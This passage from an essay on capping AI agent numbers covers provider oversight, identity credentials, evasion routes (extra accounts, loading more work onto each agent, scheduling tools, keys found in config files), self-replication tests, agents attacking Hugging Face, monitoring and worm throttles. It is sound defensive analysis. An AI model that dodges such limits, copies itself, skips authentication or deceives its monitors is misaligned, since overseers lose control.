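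A provider's view of a customer's agents depends on what it hosts. Anthropic can see the tree of agents when it runs the harness itself, as it does for Managed Agents. A company that only rents out virtual machines can see processor use and network traffic, but usually not the programs running inside. A customer's agents may also be split between providers, so that neither sees them all. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, AWS sets the limits for models on its Bedrock service, whereas Anthropic manages those for Claude Platform on AWS. One customer may therefore have some agents under each company's limits.

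Harnesses could fix part of this by labelling each request with an identifier for its tree of agents. The provider could then limit each tree separately and alert the customer when one grew unusually fast. The label would help careful customers who make mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a customer who left it out on purpose.

Having more information doesn't guarantee noticing a problem sooner. Anthropic had the full transcripts of the January 2026 break-in and still took months to find it. A provider looking at a stranger's traffic has less information, so it seems unrealistic to expect that providers will usually be the ones to notice a fault.

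Cloud providers' controls are most useful for stopping agents that have already multiplied out of control. If a provider suspends an account, every agent that depends on it halts at its next call to the model, regardless of which agent started it or whether its orchestrator is still running, so nobody has to find orphaned subagents first. However, a command that is already running on another computer will continue, and the customer's agents that are working properly will stop too, perhaps halfway through a change. A company can get most of the benefit with less disruption by giving its agents their own workspace and access keys, so that it can cut them off without shutting down everything else.

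### Knowing who the customer is

A customer can get around an account limit by opening another account, so enforcing the limit requires some knowledge of who owns each account. A provider might rely on a payment card, check a business registration or ask for an identity document. The stricter checks reduce privacy because they tie a person's name to everything they ask a model, in a database that a hacker could steal or a government could demand. They also exclude people who lack the right documents, and deter those, such as journalists and dissidents, who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

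As an alternative, providers already give unfamiliar accounts less access. Anthropic starts some new organizations below its standard limits and raises their limits as they build up a history. New AWS accounts may also get reduced quotas, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, and DigitalOcean withholds Anthropic's models and most of OpenAI's from its two lowest tiers. This approach protects privacy much better, but a patient customer can build up histories on several accounts at once.

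Identity checks make more sense above a high threshold. If a provider asked for proof of identity only from customers who wanted to run hundreds of agents, the great majority of customers would never have to supply it. For human oversight, though, a telephone number is more useful than a passport, which shows who owns an account but not whether anyone is watching the agents. A provider that sees a surge in the number of agents needs to reach someone who knows what the agents are doing and has the authority to stop them.

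### Should providers have a duty?

Some people want to make providers responsible for the safety of what runs on their computers. In 2024, for instance, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. Such training is relatively easy to spot because it occupies many processors for weeks. A few hundred agents may use no more computing power than a busy chatbot, so a rule designed for training would mostly miss them.

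The argument for requiring cloud providers to enforce limits is that they are well placed to do so. There are far fewer providers than companies using agents, agents mostly can't tamper with providers' usage meters, and providers can stop every instance in an account at once. Without a requirement, they have a financial incentive to raise limits as soon as they have the capacity.

Giving providers a general duty to prevent runaway agents would still be a poor idea. A provider doesn't know how many runs a customer's reviewers can check, or whether 10,000 agents are the result of a fault or a planned attempt at a mathematical proof. If it were liable for every failure, it would probably read far more of its customers' work and suspend accounts on weak evidence. Some customers would then move to less careful providers or run open models themselves, where no provider would measure their use.

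A narrower duty looks more workable. The customer would choose the limit, and the provider would have to enforce it. The company in the example could declare 15 starts an hour for agents that its provider hosts, or a daily spending limit for those it runs itself. The provider would alert a named person when use came near the limit. A reduction would take effect immediately, while an increase would need that person's approval and a delay at least as long as the company's oversight cycle. A reckless customer could still set the limit far too high, but neither an agent that obtained an administrator's key nor an engineer under pressure could raise it within seconds.

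## How limits are evaded, and how evasion shows

Even a limit that nobody can raise quickly applies only to the agents that are counted. People can get around it by spreading work over several accounts, giving each agent more to do, starting agents in ways the counter doesn't track, or running a model on their own hardware or in another country. They may do this without meaning to evade the limit, as when a developer opens a second account to meet a deadline.

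### Several accounts

The example company's rate limit allows up to 70 starts in a four-hour oversight cycle. If the limit applied to each account separately, someone with five accounts could make 350 starts without exceeding the limit on any of them. An employee in a hurry might add a personal account, a firm might use subsidiaries or several providers, and a criminal might open accounts with stolen payment cards.

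A provider can look for accounts that share a card, a network address or nearly identical instructions. An account that becomes busy within minutes of another reaching its limit is also suspicious. These signs mostly disappear when the accounts are with different providers, since each sees only its own customers' traffic. The company is better placed to notice, because it pays all the bills. If its log shows 120 runs a day at about a dollar each and its invoices come to $300 a day, either the runs cost more than it thought or some activity is missing from the log. Invoices won't reveal an account that an employee pays for privately.

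Some online services try to prevent duplicate accounts by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this does not carry over easily to agents, whose uniqueness would have to depend on their model, operator and declared capabilities. One person may legitimately run a thousand copies of the same agent, so it seems more useful to identify each operator and count all the agents that operator runs.

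### More work in each agent

A team with 360 tasks and a budget of 120 runs a day can give each agent three tasks. The number of runs stays at 120, but at six minutes a task, the work needs 36 hours of review a day instead of 12. This may well be the most common way around a limit, because it can happen without anyone intending it. For example, when a harness refuses to start a subagent, the orchestrator often does the work itself.

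Operators can evade a limit on the number of agents by giving each agent more work, which shows up as a rise in tokens, tool calls or running time per agent while the number of agents stays flat. A slow rise is weak evidence of evasion, since better models can do more in one run. A jump in the week a limit takes effect suggests that operators have shifted work to the agents they are allowed rather than reduced it. A lifespan or token budget for each agent makes this harder, and so does a limit on review minutes instead of agents.

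A user can also keep one agent alive and wake it for task after task. Takashita's budget on activations would cover this if it counted each time an agent wakes as well as each new agent.

### Routes the counter does not cover

Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool its harness gave it. Of the 143 tools, six could start another agent and five could schedule an agent to act later. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and this was a single session of a single product, so the numbers are only an illustration. A counter that monitored only the tools for starting agents would miss the ones for scheduling them. A scheduled agent doesn't add to a count of running agents while it is idle, and it can start running at night, when nobody has recently asked for anything.

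Blocking tools by name does not reliably close such routes. Takashita worked out that if the harness removed every tool named for a given effect but left the shell, which runs arbitrary commands, five of the ten kinds of effect would remain possible. The shell could not start another agent, but only because it lacked the necessary credential. Keeping the provider's keys where agents can't read them is therefore important, because an agent that finds a key in a configuration file could start sessions that the harness never handles.

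An operator can also search for uncounted routes in advance. Takashita built a checker that reads a program's code and follows every path from each entry point to each dangerous function. It found all eight forbidden paths that Takashita had planted in a trading application, whereas checking against a list of forbidden names found two. On a second application, it first reported only three of the 11 functions that could reach something dangerous, because it could not yet follow some features of that code. A company that relies on such a checker would still want an independent count, which the provider's meter can supply.

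This comparison is easier with ordinary agents, because Claude Code, Codex and similar tools attach a session identifier to the commands they launch. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how a company can carry these identifiers into its Amazon cloud logs, so that administrators can distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop. An identifier that appears in the cloud logs but not in the harness's own log would be a good reason to investigate. The method catches forgotten scripts and careless users, but not someone who deliberately removes the identifier.

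### Private hardware and other countries

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. When someone runs one on their own computers, no provider can meter their requests or suspend their account. This doesn't have to take much hardware. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested a capable open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a single data-center processor.

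Many people who run agents on their own machines have good reasons, such as keeping medical records inside a hospital. Criminals can do it too, and from outside the two look much alike. Purchases of processors and heavy use of electricity are weak signs. The clearest sign usually appears when the agents act on somebody else's service, which may receive a burst of similar requests. A limit built into the harness still restrains people who keep the default settings, but the machine's owner can remove it, as some Windows users once did with a limit on network connections. Limits set by the services that agents act on are harder to remove. A bank, for example, can cap payments per account whatever model is behind them, which limits what agents can do at that bank but not how many agents there are.

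Moving to another jurisdiction is mainly an option for firms and organized criminals. A firm might rent processors abroad or run its agents through a foreign subsidiary. Either would leave evidence in leases, invoices and data transfers, and the firm's computing use at home would fall while its output stayed the same. A rule that applied wherever a firm sells its services would be harder to escape than one that applied only where its servers are.

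Agreement between countries would help, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found little basis for it in April. Of the five jurisdictions it compared, the EU focuses on telling people when they are dealing with AI, China on labeling what AI produces and registering public services, and Japan on voluntary principles. None had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent exceeds its mandate. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem for companies. As agents begin to deal with unknown agents on the open internet, control depends increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure that no single company runs.

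### Why counting needs identity

Several of these evasions work because the counter has no way to link agents that belong together. Giving every agent an identifier may not solve this, because an identifier can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent as configured, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated to it. A limit on instances requires identifying each process and linking it to a person, so that one owner's agents can be added up. Standards writers are still working this out. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they have often been imprecise about whether an identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it.

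A company could count a whole tree of agents by extending the inherited identity in Malhotra's design. An identity service would issue the first agent a credential that identifies the instance, the tree and the accountable owner. For each subagent, the harness would request another credential, and the service would deduct one permit from the tree's allowance before issuing it. Models and company systems would reject any process without a valid credential. A script could still start an uncounted agent, but that agent couldn't do much. Using several accounts would not get around the limit, as long as every provider required credentials from the same service.

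Such a count can fail when several requests arrive at once. Suppose a tree has used 119 of its 120 permits and ten agents each request a subagent at the same moment. If the service checks all ten requests before it records any of them, it will issue ten credentials instead of one. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for delegated transactions that avoids the equivalent problem by reserving capacity against both the individual and the total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

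The count also fails if agents can share credentials, because fifty processes could then be counted as one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. This is hard to enforce with software alone. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone can copy an agent along with its key, and that the copies are indistinguishable unless the credential is bound to particular hardware.

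The owner's name is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that a human owner delegate authority to each agent for a fixed period and be able to revoke it early. In a tree of agents, revoking the first agent's authority should also invalidate the credentials of every agent below it.

### How far the standards have got

Identifying each instance is already practical inside a single company. Under an open standard called SPIFFE, software checks properties of a process, such as which program image it came from, before giving it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production with related standards.

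Methods for tracing a chain of delegation are much less mature. In April, no production-ready standard let every service along a chain of agents verify which person had authorized the first agent. The draft that came closest, AIMS, had a security section that read "TODO Security". AIMS was then an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) now places it in an IETF working group. It also describes two independent proposals for authorizing agents that are both called AAuth. Work on auditing what agents do with delegated authority is at an earlier stage. At the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, it had only a preliminary session, whose agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope of a possible group and allowed no presentations of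 draft solutions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) left open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to hardware. By October, the agency had published a set of design principles, presented in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project concerns agents inside enterprises and does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. Starting with enterprises is sensible, but it leaves out the people most likely to evade a limit.

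Most companies don't yet use the identifiers available for agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A service that receives a shared key can't distinguish one agent from a thousand. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, adds that agents on a user's own computer often act under the user's account, which makes a central register hard to keep. Even companies that do issue identifiers may not be able to combine them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format, so a tree of agents that spans two platforms could appear as two unrelated trees.

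Better standards would still leave gaps. A credential proves which process is making a request but doesn't show how much work that process is doing, so it doesn't prevent someone from giving each agent three tasks. The harness also has to run the identity checks, rather than leaving them to the model. In one experiment that *Toward Web 4.0* cites, agents sometimes agreed to skip authentication.

Identifying agents also reduces people's privacy. Flanagan gives the example of an agent finding a flight that suits its user's medical condition, so that the user can attend a job interview without an employer finding out. Anyone who could link that agent to the user's other agents would learn a great deal about the user. Counting agents when they receive credentials, rather than when they use them, would reduce this problem. Only the identity service would need to know the owner and the tree, and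 an airline would see only that the agent had a valid permit. The identity service would still hold a sensitive record, so each company has a reason to run its own service where it can.

### Models that copy themselves

All the evasions so far involve agents that somebody is paying to run. If an agent copied itself to other people's computers, the copies would appear in neither the count of agents nor the bill for running them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights and supporting software, on other machines without human supervision.

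The first well-known demonstration of self-replication came in December 2024, when Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that existing AI systems could copy themselves. In such early demonstrations, the agent already had access to the machine that received the copy. A 2025 study by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute instead tested many of the separate skills an agent would need to replicate, and its results suggested that the models of the time fell short. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared this study with a 2025 study by Pan's group. It judged self-replication "weakly plausible" based on one study and "weakly implausible" based on the other, and called the evidence as a whole speculative.

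That verdict rests on two studies from 2025, and Palisade Research has since reported stronger results. In its May 2026 tests, models broke into a target machine and set up a working replica there without help. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 6% for the older Claude Opus 4 and 0% for GPT-5. Some replicas then hacked a new machine and produced another replica, in a chain of three hops. Newer models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what current models could do in the same test.

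In Takashita's branching model, a population can keep growing only if each copy produces more than one other on average. At a 33% success rate, a copy that made three independent attempts would produce an average of 0.99 others, and the population would eventually die out. With four attempts the average would be 1.32, and the population could keep growing. At 6%, each copy would need 17 attempts to pass the threshold. This rough calculation is not a forecast, because real machines may be much harder to break into than test targets, and their owners may notice and remove the copies. The studies also don't show a population surviving for long while it finds new computing power and avoids detection. But the remaining obstacles are mostly the security of other people's computers, which a limit on agent numbers does not improve.

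### Whom a limit still binds

Limits work best against accidents, because nobody is trying to evade the limit. If a runaway orchestrator keeps requesting more subagents, its harness needs only a simple counter to refuse every request past the limit.

Limits also hold for most careless users, as long as the approved route is the convenient one. NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials with their agents until the secure way is also the easy way, and a second account is tempting for much the same reason. If a company sets its limit too low, its logs may therefore show fewer agents while its invoices stay the same.

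An agent working towards a goal is harder to classify, because it may try another route after a refusal without being asked. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that isolation can fail. How well a limit binds such an agent depends mainly on whether the agent can reach the keys, the counter or the identity service.

A determined firm can evade almost any limit for a while, but it can't easily do so in secret. Employees have to open the accounts, and the processors and invoices leave records that an auditor can compare with the number of agents the firm declared. Without audits, a limit would mostly restrict firms that intended to comply anyway.

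Providers limit criminals with stolen accounts to some extent, since they give new accounts less capacity and can close them. But criminals who run open-weight models on their own processors can run as many agents as their hardware allows, and the only other limits they are likely to meet are those of the services they attack.

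## Keeping limits from blocking legitimate work

Limits restrict the people who obey them most, and some of those people have good reasons to run many agents. How much they lose depends on what the extra agents would have achieved.

### What more agents achieve

The Navier–Stokes run is the most famous success for large numbers of agents, but smaller experiments give a better idea of where the gains come from. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a research-level mathematics problem set. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organization solved 78%. In the phased organization, agents explore different lines of reasoning, and a team then checks each promising answer. This is meant to keep agents from all settling on the same idea too early,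 as they tend to do when they collaborate.

The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems, so each step up is only five problems, and luck could account for part of it. The scores also don't separate the effect of having more agents from that of organization, since a phased organization can use more agents and more computing than a team of four. In another of the group's experiments, ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams on a benchmark called ProgramLab. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, and because the number of agents was fixed, that gain came from organization alone. Which structure did better depended on the task.

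*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) more cleanly separates the gains from extra computing and from working together. Across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the strongest member of a team scored 48.8% alone. The same agent scored 58.7% when given as much computing as the whole team, and the team scored 66.7%. Extra computing therefore accounts for about ten points of the gain, and working together for another eight. Teams helped most on benchmarks where they could recognize correct reasoning once a member had produced it.

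Starting new instances can help even when total computing stays the same. A single agent working on an open-ended research problem often gets stuck on one approach. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) periodically split such an agent into several copies, which kept its files but started with an empty conversation, and then continued from whichever copy scored highest. On 13 long tasks, this beat a single run by 66% and the best of several independent runs by 44%, with equal computing. By those figures, the best independent run beat the single run by only about 15%.

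This method uses no more computing than a single run, so a token quota wouldn't affect it. A strict concurrency cap needn't either, since the copies could in principle run one after another. But a low limit on the total number of copies would rule it out.

Separate instances are also useful for checking work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which compares ways of using agents in economic theory, found that a solo agent was fastest but had no independent check, so its blind spots ended up in the finished theorems. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), a verifier agent ran more than 6,000 tests on a team's physics formula and twice found errors that the team then fixed. That was a single run on one problem, so it doesn't show how often a verifier helps.

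### The case for fewer agents

Anthropic sells tools for running many agents, but it now advises some customers to use fewer. Its *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that gave each department its own subagent and ended up with hundreds that overlapped, lost details when passing work to each other, and had no clear owner. In its comparisons across several companies, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often did better work than a group of subagents, faster and at lower cost. One customer found that a single agent ran roughly twice as fast.

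That last figure is weak evidence. It comes from one company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and others could get different results. A badly designed group of subagents could also be slow for reasons unrelated to its size. The explanation is more convincing than the figure, at least for some tasks. In online shopping, for example, the cart, the budget and the customer's preferences all belong to one conversation, and passing them between agents uses tokens, takes time and loses context, as 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026) reports.

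GitHub has stronger evidence from its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. It changed the guidance so that the agent handled simple tasks itself and delegated only broad or independent ones, then compared the two versions in a randomized test on real users. Tool failures per session fell by 23%, and waiting times in the slowest sessions fell by 5%, with no measurable loss of quality. But the new guidance still allows delegation where it helps, while a cap limits useful and wasteful delegation alike. The result is therefore better evidence for improving how agents decide when to delegate than for setting a low cap.

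### Where a low cap costs little

The cost of a concurrency cap depends mainly on how much of a job agents can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up from $s$ agents when a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The rest of the work takes just as long however many agents there are. For a job that would take one agent ten hours, the law gives these minimum times:

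| Share of the work that can run in parallel | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 hours | 8.1 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 50% | 6.0 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 2.1 hours | 0.6 hours | 0.2 hours |

A cap of five agents barely slows the job in the top row, but it makes the job in the bottom row take about ten times as long as it would with 100 agents.

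Real teams tend to do worse than the law allows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming subtasks. When most subtasks depended on one another, teams with preassigned work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. Across all the tasks, the median speed-up was 1.36 for preassigned teams and 0.88 for teams whose agents chose their own subtasks, so the typical team of the second kind was slower than one agent. Agents in these teams overwrote each other's files, and the teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams. Newer models may coordinate better, but they can't make dependent steps run in parallel.

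A low cap on the number of agents therefore probably does little to hinder customer conversations, small code changes, and jobs in which each step needs the result of the one before. It hinders work much more when the task is to search many documents, test many programs, or try many solutions when a good one is easy to recognize. A cap should also leave room for verification, since it needs only a few extra agents and skimping on it is unwise.

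### How limits do harm

Some of the worst harm comes from limits that take effect halfway through a job. Suppose an orchestrator uses one subagent per file to rename a function that appears in 40 files. With the example company's burst of 10 and rate of 15 starts an hour, ten subagents start immediately and the last starts two hours later. In the meantime, some files use the new name and others the old one, so the program may not run. If a total budget runs out after 25 files, the program stays broken until somebody steps in.

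The harness can avoid leaving the job half done by reserving all 40 starts before it allows the first, or by refusing the whole job if it can't. The agents can also work on a separate copy of the program and replace the original only when every file is ready. Neither fix makes the job faster.

A limit can also slow the response to an emergency. Suppose a runaway orchestrator has emptied the company's token bucket, and an engineer wants 20 agents to find out which customer records it changed. The last agent wouldn't start for 80 minutes. The company could keep 20 starts in reserve for whoever is on call, behind a login that agents can't use. Using the reserve should not require a new approval, because the delay that stops an agent with a stolen key from raising a limit would also hold up the engineer.

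Providers' tiers depend largely on spending, and large customers can negotiate, so a university group with ten careful reviewers may get a lower limit than a company with two reviewers and a large budget. Basing limits on review capacity would fix this, although small teams would still get lower limits than large ones. Providers would also have to verify how many reviewers each customer had.

### Overseers need agents too

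Oversight itself can require a very large number of agents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often in large nested trees, to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

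The investigators started with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, which any OpenAI customer gets after buying $500 of credit. At their request, OpenAI raised it to 180 million and then to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 98 minutes at the first limit and 10 minutes at the last. The difference mattered because the investigators had only six days and each pass raised a new question. Wijk and colleagues say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

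They also used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Under the monthly spending caps on Anthropic's standard tiers, an outside group would need two months to spend that much on the highest tier and 67 years on the lowest. Independent investigators thus depend on a provider's goodwill, even when they are investigating that provider. A standing arrangement for accredited investigators would be safer, because a less cooperative company could refuse to help.

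Everyday monitoring also uses agents. If the example company assigns one monitor to each working agent and counts both toward its limit of 15 starts an hour, it can start only seven or eight working runs an hour, or 60 a day. That is half of what its reviewers could handle. Sharing one allowance is also dangerous, because a runaway orchestrator could use up every start and leave none for the monitors that might notice it.

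Exempting monitors from the limit is the simplest solution, but the exemption should depend on what an instance can do, and the harness should decide which instances qualify. If a label were enough, an orchestrator or a hurried developer could avoid the limit by calling workers "reviewers". Even a real monitor may start subagents of its own, as the investigators' agents did. A monitor could therefore have permission to read logs and send reports to people, but not to change files, contact the agents it watches or start anything except more monitors. The company would start monitors from a separate bucket with its own maximum, which preserves capacity for monitoring without allowing an unlimited number of agents.

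Monitors also take up people's time. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation wrote well over a thousand pages for three investigators. At two minutes a page, a thousand pages would take one person 33 hours to read. The investigators had to rely heavily on the agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out deception because it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. A company should therefore limit the number of reports its monitors send to people, and plant faults to check that the monitors find them. Using a different model for monitoring might help.

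### Making limits more flexible

A larger burst allowance is the easiest remedy, and it suits jobs that need a few more agents at once. Raising the company's burst from 10 to 40 would let the 40-file job start almost immediately, but it would also increase the exposure over a four-hour cycle from 70 to 100. Raising the burst to 500 for a job that might happen once a year would increase the exposure to 560 on every day when the bucket was full.

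Higher limits for reversible or sandboxed work are more selective, because they allow more agents where a fault does little damage and leave the limit on risky work unchanged. Deciding what counts as reversible is difficult. Someone can restore a file from a backup, but can't take back an email that a customer has read. A company should probably test a sandbox's isolation before allowing hundreds of agents inside.

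A company could also earn a higher limit by building a good record. This is fairer to small organizations than a limit based on spending, but a good record takes many runs to establish. If $n$ runs show no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, about 1% of runs could still be faulty. In a laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved only 39% of silent mistakes. If reviewers notice the same share of faults, the true rate after 300 clean runs could be as high as 2.6%. The record also describes a particular model, harness and kind of task, so it loses much of its value when the company changes any of them. If the company planted faults and its reviewers found them, that would be better evidence than a long period without complaints.

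Fast appeals can keep a limit from stopping a job that nobody expected to be large, but they work best as a rare exception. Whoever decides them must be awake, understand the work and be willing to refuse. A provider that can answer at any hour knows little about the job, and a small company that does understand it may have nobody available at night. If reviewers approve nearly every appeal, as Claude Code users do with permission prompts, appeals add delay without much protection.

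Booking extra agents in advance is slower but gives people time to think. The company states how many agents it needs, when, for what task and with which permissions, and names a person who can stop them. The extra allowance expires when the job ends. Booking doesn't help in an emergency, and it suits planned work much better than exploratory work, where nobody knows beforehand how many agents will be useful.

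### Five hundred agents for one night

Suppose the company may start 15 agents an hour but needs 500 between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Its ordinary limit allows 160 in those ten hours, including the burst. The best remedy depends on whether the agents must act on live systems.

If the job is to check 500 contracts against a new law, the agents can work in a sandbox, where each gets a copy of one contract and can write only to a results folder. The company sets a separate budget of 500 sandboxed starts, which expires at eight, and its ordinary limit still covers everything else. At a dollar a run, a fault that ruined every result would waste about $500. That equals the monthly spending cap on Anthropic's lowest tier, so a small firm might have to ask its provider for a higher cap.

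In the morning, the reviewers could spend half a day checking a random sample of 60 results. If a flaw affects 5% of the contracts, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected result, though a reviewer still has to recognize it. If the sample looks sound, the company can use the results for low-stakes decisions and have a person check any other result before relying on it for something important.

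If the job is to move 500 customers to a new billing system overnight, a sandbox isn't enough, because the agents have to change real accounts. The company should book the run in advance, with a budget of 500 starts at 50 an hour and a burst of no more than 10. Over its usual four-hour oversight cycle, up to 210 faulty instances could start, far more than the 50 it has decided it could cope with. To stay within 50, it needs an engineer on duty who can notice a fault and stop the run within 48 minutes. It should also move 20 accounts that afternoon as a trial, check all of them before the night run, and keep the old billing records so that people can undo mistakes.

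The sandbox is the better choice whenever the job allows it, because it doesn't depend on someone reacting quickly at night. In either case, the company should count the extra runs against its reviewers' time, or regular bookings would become a higher limit. Checking 500 runs at six minutes each takes 50 hours, and its two reviewers have 60 hours a week between them. If the company did this every week and checked every run, the reviewers would have time for only 20 ordinary runs a day.

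## What earlier rate limits achieved

Hardly anyone has tested limits on agent numbers, so most of the figures for the example company are calculations. Rate limits have been tried in other fields where something moved faster than people could respond. One worked very well in the laboratory, and another was in force for four trading days.

### Throttling computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) cites an estimate that the Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes. Antivirus software relied on signatures, patterns that identify known viruses, and skilled people had to write a new one for each virus. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed slowing worms automatically because they spread far faster than people could react.

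An uninfected computer mostly reconnects to machines it has contacted recently and rarely contacts more than one new machine a second, while an infected one tries to reach as many different machines as it can. The throttle that Twycross and Williamson built at HP Labs therefore limits only connections to new machines. It keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses and immediately allows connections to them. It queues all other connections and releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections.

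A worm that attempts $v$ new connections a second adds $v$ to the queue while the throttle removes one, so the time until the throttle blocks it is roughly

$$t = \frac{100}{v-1}$$

seconds. The formula gives 100 seconds for a worm that makes two attempts a second and 5.3 seconds for one that makes 20. The measured times were close to that, and the fastest worms stopped sooner than the formula predicts. The table combines these results with those from an article by the same team in the March 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin.

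| Worm | Connection attempts per second | Time until the throttle blocked it | Connections that got out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106 seconds | 104 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11 seconds | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The slowest worm in the table made the most connections before it filled the queue. A worm that attempted one new connection a second would never have filled it. The HP team accepted this weakness because other defenses already dealt with slow worms.

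The throttle hardly affected ordinary work. In a two-month trial with three users, 97.8% of about 82,000 connections went through without delay. Nearly all the rest waited one or two seconds, and the longest delay, five seconds, happened once. The users didn't notice the delays. Three people are a small sample, but the queue never held more than five connections, far below the threshold of 100. The throttle was unsuitable for some machines, such as web crawlers and network scanners, because their normal traffic looks like a worm's. If a worm infected a crawler and spread by the protocol the crawler uses, the throttle could not contain it.

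Stopping one infected machine is much easier than stopping an outbreak. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on an isolated network of 16 machines, varied how many had the throttle, and ran each setting ten times.

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
| 25% | Little change | About 75% |
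| 50% | Little change | Less than half |
| 75% | About half infected after 20 minutes | About 10% |
| All | No spread | Quickly falls to zero |

Even low adoption reduced traffic, but the infection didn't slow much until well over half the machines had the throttle. An unthrottled machine could keep infecting others for as long as it ran. The two accounts differ on what happened with 75% of machines throttled. In the *Virus Bulletin* article, the worm reached all 16 machines in about an hour, whereas Twycross and Williamson report that it had not done so after 70 minutes. Nimda targets nearby machines more often, so a small network was a hard test for the throttle.

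Adoption was also a problem commercially. HP announced a product called Virus Throttler in early 2004 and shelved it that summer. It needed changes to the operating system, and "we don't own Windows", HP's technology chief, Tony Redmond, says in IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling product*. Redmond also admitted that it was harder to sell than software that fixes vulnerable machines, because it acts only after a virus has got in. The throttle mostly protects other people's computers, so buyers have little reason to pay for it. HP later solved the Windows problem with a network driver and planned to release the product for servers and network switches in early 2005, according to TechNewsWorld's *HP Claims Virus Throttler Snuffs Out Worms*.

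A company that limits its own agents has a better incentive, because a runaway orchestrator often damages the company's own systems first. The throttle's queue threshold also seems worth copying. The example company's rate limit alone allows 70 starts in a four-hour cycle. Suppose its harness also blocks all new starts once 100 requests are waiting, without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. An orchestrator that requests a subagent every second would reach that threshold in just under two minutes, when only the initial burst of ten had started.

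The comparison with worms fails when a legitimate job produces the same pattern. An orchestrator with 500 contracts to check would fill the queue as fast as a faulty one, unless someone had booked the job in advance. The comparison also fails because a worm has to contact new machines to do its work, whereas an agent can do serious damage alone, as Malhotra's cleanup agent did.

### The connection limit in Windows

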